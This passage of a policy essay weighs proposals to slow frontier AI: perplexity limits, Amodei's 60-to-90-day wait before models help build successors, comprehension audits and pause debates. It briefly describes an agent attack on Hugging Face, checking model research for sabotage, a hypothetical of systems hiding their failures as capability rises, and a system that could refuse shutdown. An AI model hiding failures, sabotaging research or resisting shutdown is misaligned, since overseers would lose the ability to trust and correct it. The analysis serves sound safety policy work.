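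Even honestly reported perplexity figures can be hard to compare. Models divide text into pieces called tokens, and Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models both give the correct word a probability of 1/4. The first treats the word as a single token, so its perplexity is 4. The second splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, so its perplexity per token is 2, although it predicts the word no better. An independent body could largely solve this by measuring perplexity per character on a shared set of texts, which Larsen and colleagues think it could assemble fairly easily.

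In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that among reasoning models anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about 52 percent as fast as that of the best such models overall. If this also held for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a year's progress would take about 23 months under a limit (16 to 34 months given the margin of error). People would have up to about twice as long to study each system, or less if companies moved their effort into other kinds of training.

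Larsen and colleagues are more worried about what happens when the limit ends. Companies would go on discovering better training methods that they could not fully use, and could apply them all at once when somebody raised or broke the limit. People would then face an unusually large jump in capability, which the limit was meant to prevent. They would prefer to restrict the search for better methods as well, but still think a perplexity limit would do more good than harm, because once companies and governments had agreed to any common standard, they could build on it.

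### Amodei's waiting period

Dario Amodei wants to slow the process by which AI helps build its successors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, written in September, Amodei (2026) says that this process had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The attack on Hugging Face also worried him, because he feared that within six to twelve months a group of agents with similar inclinations and greater ability could take over computers across the whole internet.

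He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, as some banks do with government supervisors. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Governments would help, because some such agreements between competitors raise legal problems. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

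*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a law that would require companies to assess the risks of their most advanced models and let outside evaluators in to test them. The government could block the training or use of a model whose safeguards had not kept up with its capabilities.

Another rule concerns recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation. Amodei points out that this comes in degrees. Anthropic has used models for years to write code that filters data, which is harmless, but a model that designed its successor with no human understanding would be dangerous. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the rule he proposes to separate the two. A company with a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to make future models more capable,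 and a government agency could lengthen the wait.

Anthropic will try a shorter version itself by waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to alignment and related projects.

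### What could people learn in 14 or 90 days?

Testers can run thousands of automated trials in an afternoon, so two weeks is enough to find common faults, but it may not be enough to find rare ones. If a certain kind of failure turns up at random, on average once every *m* days, the chance of seeing at least one in *T* days is 1 − e^(−*T*/*m*).

| Average time between failures | Chance of seeing one in 14 days | In 60 days | In 90 days |
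|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 37% | 86% | 95% |
| 1 year | 4% | 15% | 22% |
| 10 years | 0.4% | 2% | 2% |

Wider use can speed this up, because faults that depend on how much people use a model will appear sooner. Amodei's rule forbids only one kind of use, so it allows this. But wider use would not have made the damage from Midgley's coolant easier to foresee, and it puts more people at risk.

People also need time to understand and fix a failure after they see it. METR published its findings on the Hugging Face attack about six weeks after it happened, so a 60-day wait would have covered the investigation but left little time for fixes. Researchers who knew exactly what was wrong with KataGo still had no lasting fix two years later.

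When the wait ended, people would know least about the forbidden use, because they would have watched the model write software and answer questions but not help build a more capable successor. Developers could reduce this distribution shift by having the model do research during the wait, checking that research for errors and sabotage, and leaving the results unused.

Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, have modelled how much time these measures would gain. They generously assumed that the wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. These are median estimates with wide uncertainty:

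| Measure | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

They estimate that the six-week postponement of pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though they think this estimate is slightly too low. The difference makes sense because researchers continue their other work during a single postponement, whereas under a standing rule they always work with somewhat older tools.

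A waiting period is easy to enforce because anyone can check when it ends, but it ends whether or not people have learned anything. Pachocki's milestone would hold companies back until they had better ways of monitoring AI, but it would be harder to enforce because somebody would have to judge whether they had them. A law could combine the two by setting a minimum wait and extending it until the developer passes an independent review.

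### Testing whether people still understand the research

That review could examine the researchers as well as the model. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, worry that AI will produce more work than people can follow long before it produces work that no expert could understand. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75 percent of their new code. By August 2026 Claude was leading 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development, meaning it completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised and approved the result. A person can supervise and approve work without understanding it. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has admitted he barely looks at raw code any more.

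In a comprehension audit, independent auditors pick a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to how a company trains its models. They study it and then question the people responsible, who may not use AI during the meeting. The meeting resembles the oral exam for a doctoral thesis, except that the team passes if each important part is understood by at least one member.

The team must thoroughly understand the design, how the code behaves and how the work was done, and be familiar with the main findings and the analysis. It doesn't have to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour any better than the rest of the industry can. If the team can't show this understanding, it must stop developing that piece of work, and the company must hold back any release that depends on it until the team can. If a unit keeps failing, the company must suspend the unit's right to release anything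 and withdraw the affected releases. Teams can appeal.

Auditors need only a sample to detect a widespread problem. If a company's staff fail to understand one in ten pieces of its research, auditing 30 pieces at random has a 96 percent chance of including at least one that they didn't understand. If they fail to understand one in a thousand, the chance is only 3 percent, so audits are a poor way to find a single act of sabotage. Kathleen Mosier and colleagues found in 1996 that people who expect to answer for a decision tend to check an automated system's work more carefully, so audits may still help.

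A team could also prepare by asking an AI system to explain the work and memorising a plausible but wrong answer. The auditors would have to understand the research well enough to notice the error, and if they relied on AI too, they could make the same mistake. An audit might also stop sound work. Nobody could have passed one on the Riemann proof in the week of its release, although the proof was correct. This risk matters less in AI research, which has no equivalent of Lean's kernel to certify work that nobody understands.

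Comprehension audits would preserve people's existing understanding of how they build AI, which would help them investigate when something went wrong. But developers could pass every audit and still not know a new model's goals, because the auditors do not require them to explain those goals, which nobody in the industry can do.

### What was in force by December 2026

No American law limited how capable AI could become or how fast it could advance, and the only limits in force were voluntary ones set by individual companies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it doesn't restrict capability. OpenAI and other companies had also promised in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work on common standards.

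| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic | In force, voluntary |
| Anthropic's postponement of its next pretraining run | In force until at least January, voluntary |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Announced as an experiment |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's publication of loss figures | Done once by each company |
| Common limits on capability | Proposed, without numbers |
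| Legal wait of 60 to 90 days | Proposed |
| Mandatory outside testing and government power to block models | Proposed |
| Comprehension audits | Proposed |
| International agreement to slow down | Proposed |

### Pausing or pacing

Lifland welcomes much of Amodei's plan but thinks it falls far short. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious. He would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to build superintelligence anyway, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing to China.

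Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that AI will bring great benefits, that authoritarian states must not build it first, and that people can build it safely. But he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The two disagree most about how long it will take to learn what people need to know. Amodei believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, even with AI doing some of the research. Neither has a record of similar problems to go on. It seems safer to plan on Lifland's view, because allowing too much time would mean losing some benefits, but people who allow two years and need ten may have no way to get the other eight.

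Amodei's case for acting now also partly supports a pause. He writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models were too simple to reveal much about the dangers, but that today's models are an almost endless source of insight. If he is right, people could learn a great deal from current models without building stronger ones. They would eventually run out of things to learn, but Amodei does not suggest they are close to that point.

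In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects to Anthropic's role. Amodei hopes to start a "race to the top", in which other companies copy Anthropic's safety practices. He admits that this works best if Anthropic leads, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, so he doesn't think the better practices make up for the faster race.

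Some politicians want to go further than a pause. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. In the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), Adam Thierer and Nicholas Thielman attack the bill as a plan for sweeping government control over AI and advanced computing. Enforcing a ban would require governments to monitor who uses large numbers of chips, but so would enforcing an international slowdown.

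### Who would gain from slower progress?

Other critics see proposals like Amodei's as regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to keep out competitors. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of this. The worry is reasonable, because complying with a rule often costs a small company nearly as much as a large one. If outside testing cost $10 million per model, a company earning $10 billion a year would spend 0.1 percent of its income on testing one, while a company earning $20 million would spend half.

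However, a wait that applies only to frontier models mostly burdens the companies already building them. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm. Those positions are hard to explain as an attempt to protect Anthropic. Investors do not seem to have expected his plans to be costly. According to Ortutay, Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay, though a single day's price can move for many reasons. Lawmakers could guard against regulatory capture by exempting small developers and preventing companies from choosing their own evaluators.

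Slowing down could also help rivals that don't slow down. Ortutay reports that Amodei calls six weeks a substantial delay because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to twelve months. Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the automation of AI research by about two months, which would use up between a sixth and a third of the American lead if China did not slow down too. Rivals might also catch up faster by stealing methods that developers had built up but could not use under a limit.

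Amodei would protect the lead by restricting chip exports to China. This may gain months, but not the many years that Lifland thinks necessary, which is why Lifland considers an agreement so important. The objection about rivals is therefore strongest against a country that slows down alone. It also doesn't show that hurrying is safe, because whoever won the race would still lack experience of superintelligence.

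### Would people be practising on the wrong systems?

People would gain experience only of systems weaker than the one they fear, however small the steps. Harms makes this point in the dispute over gradual progress, and no waiting period solves the problem. Small steps do narrow the gap between the last system people have studied and the next, which can help a great deal if behaviour changes smoothly.

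Suppose the number of failures in a thousand tasks is the square of a system's capability score, but nobody knows this. People have seen 36 failures at a score of 6 and 64 at a score of 8. They extend the trend in a straight line and expect 92 failures at a score of 10, but the true number is 100. If they had moved up one point at a time, they would have seen 64 failures at 8 and 81 at 9, and expected 98 at 10. Halving the step cuts the error from 8 to 2.

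Suppose that systems with scores above 9.5 start to hide their failures. People who move up in steps of a tenth of a point will predict the number of failures at 9.5 almost perfectly, then see far fewer than they expected at 9.6. They might mistake this for progress. If they moved slowly and distrusted results that looked too good, they would at least have a chance to investigate before going further. If they moved in steps of two points, the first system that gave them any reason for suspicion would already be much more capable.

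The same difficulty arises at the point where a system could first overpower people, since no weaker system has had that choice. Altman and Brockman's limit could avoid the problem if it stayed below that point, because people do not need experience of a system that nobody builds. They would go without whatever such a system could have given them, as Conitzer's ants went without the medicine. But people do not know where that point is, and the limits Altman and Brockman describe would loosen over time. Each time a developer asked to raise the limit, somebody would have to decide whether the next system might be the first that could refuse to be switched off.
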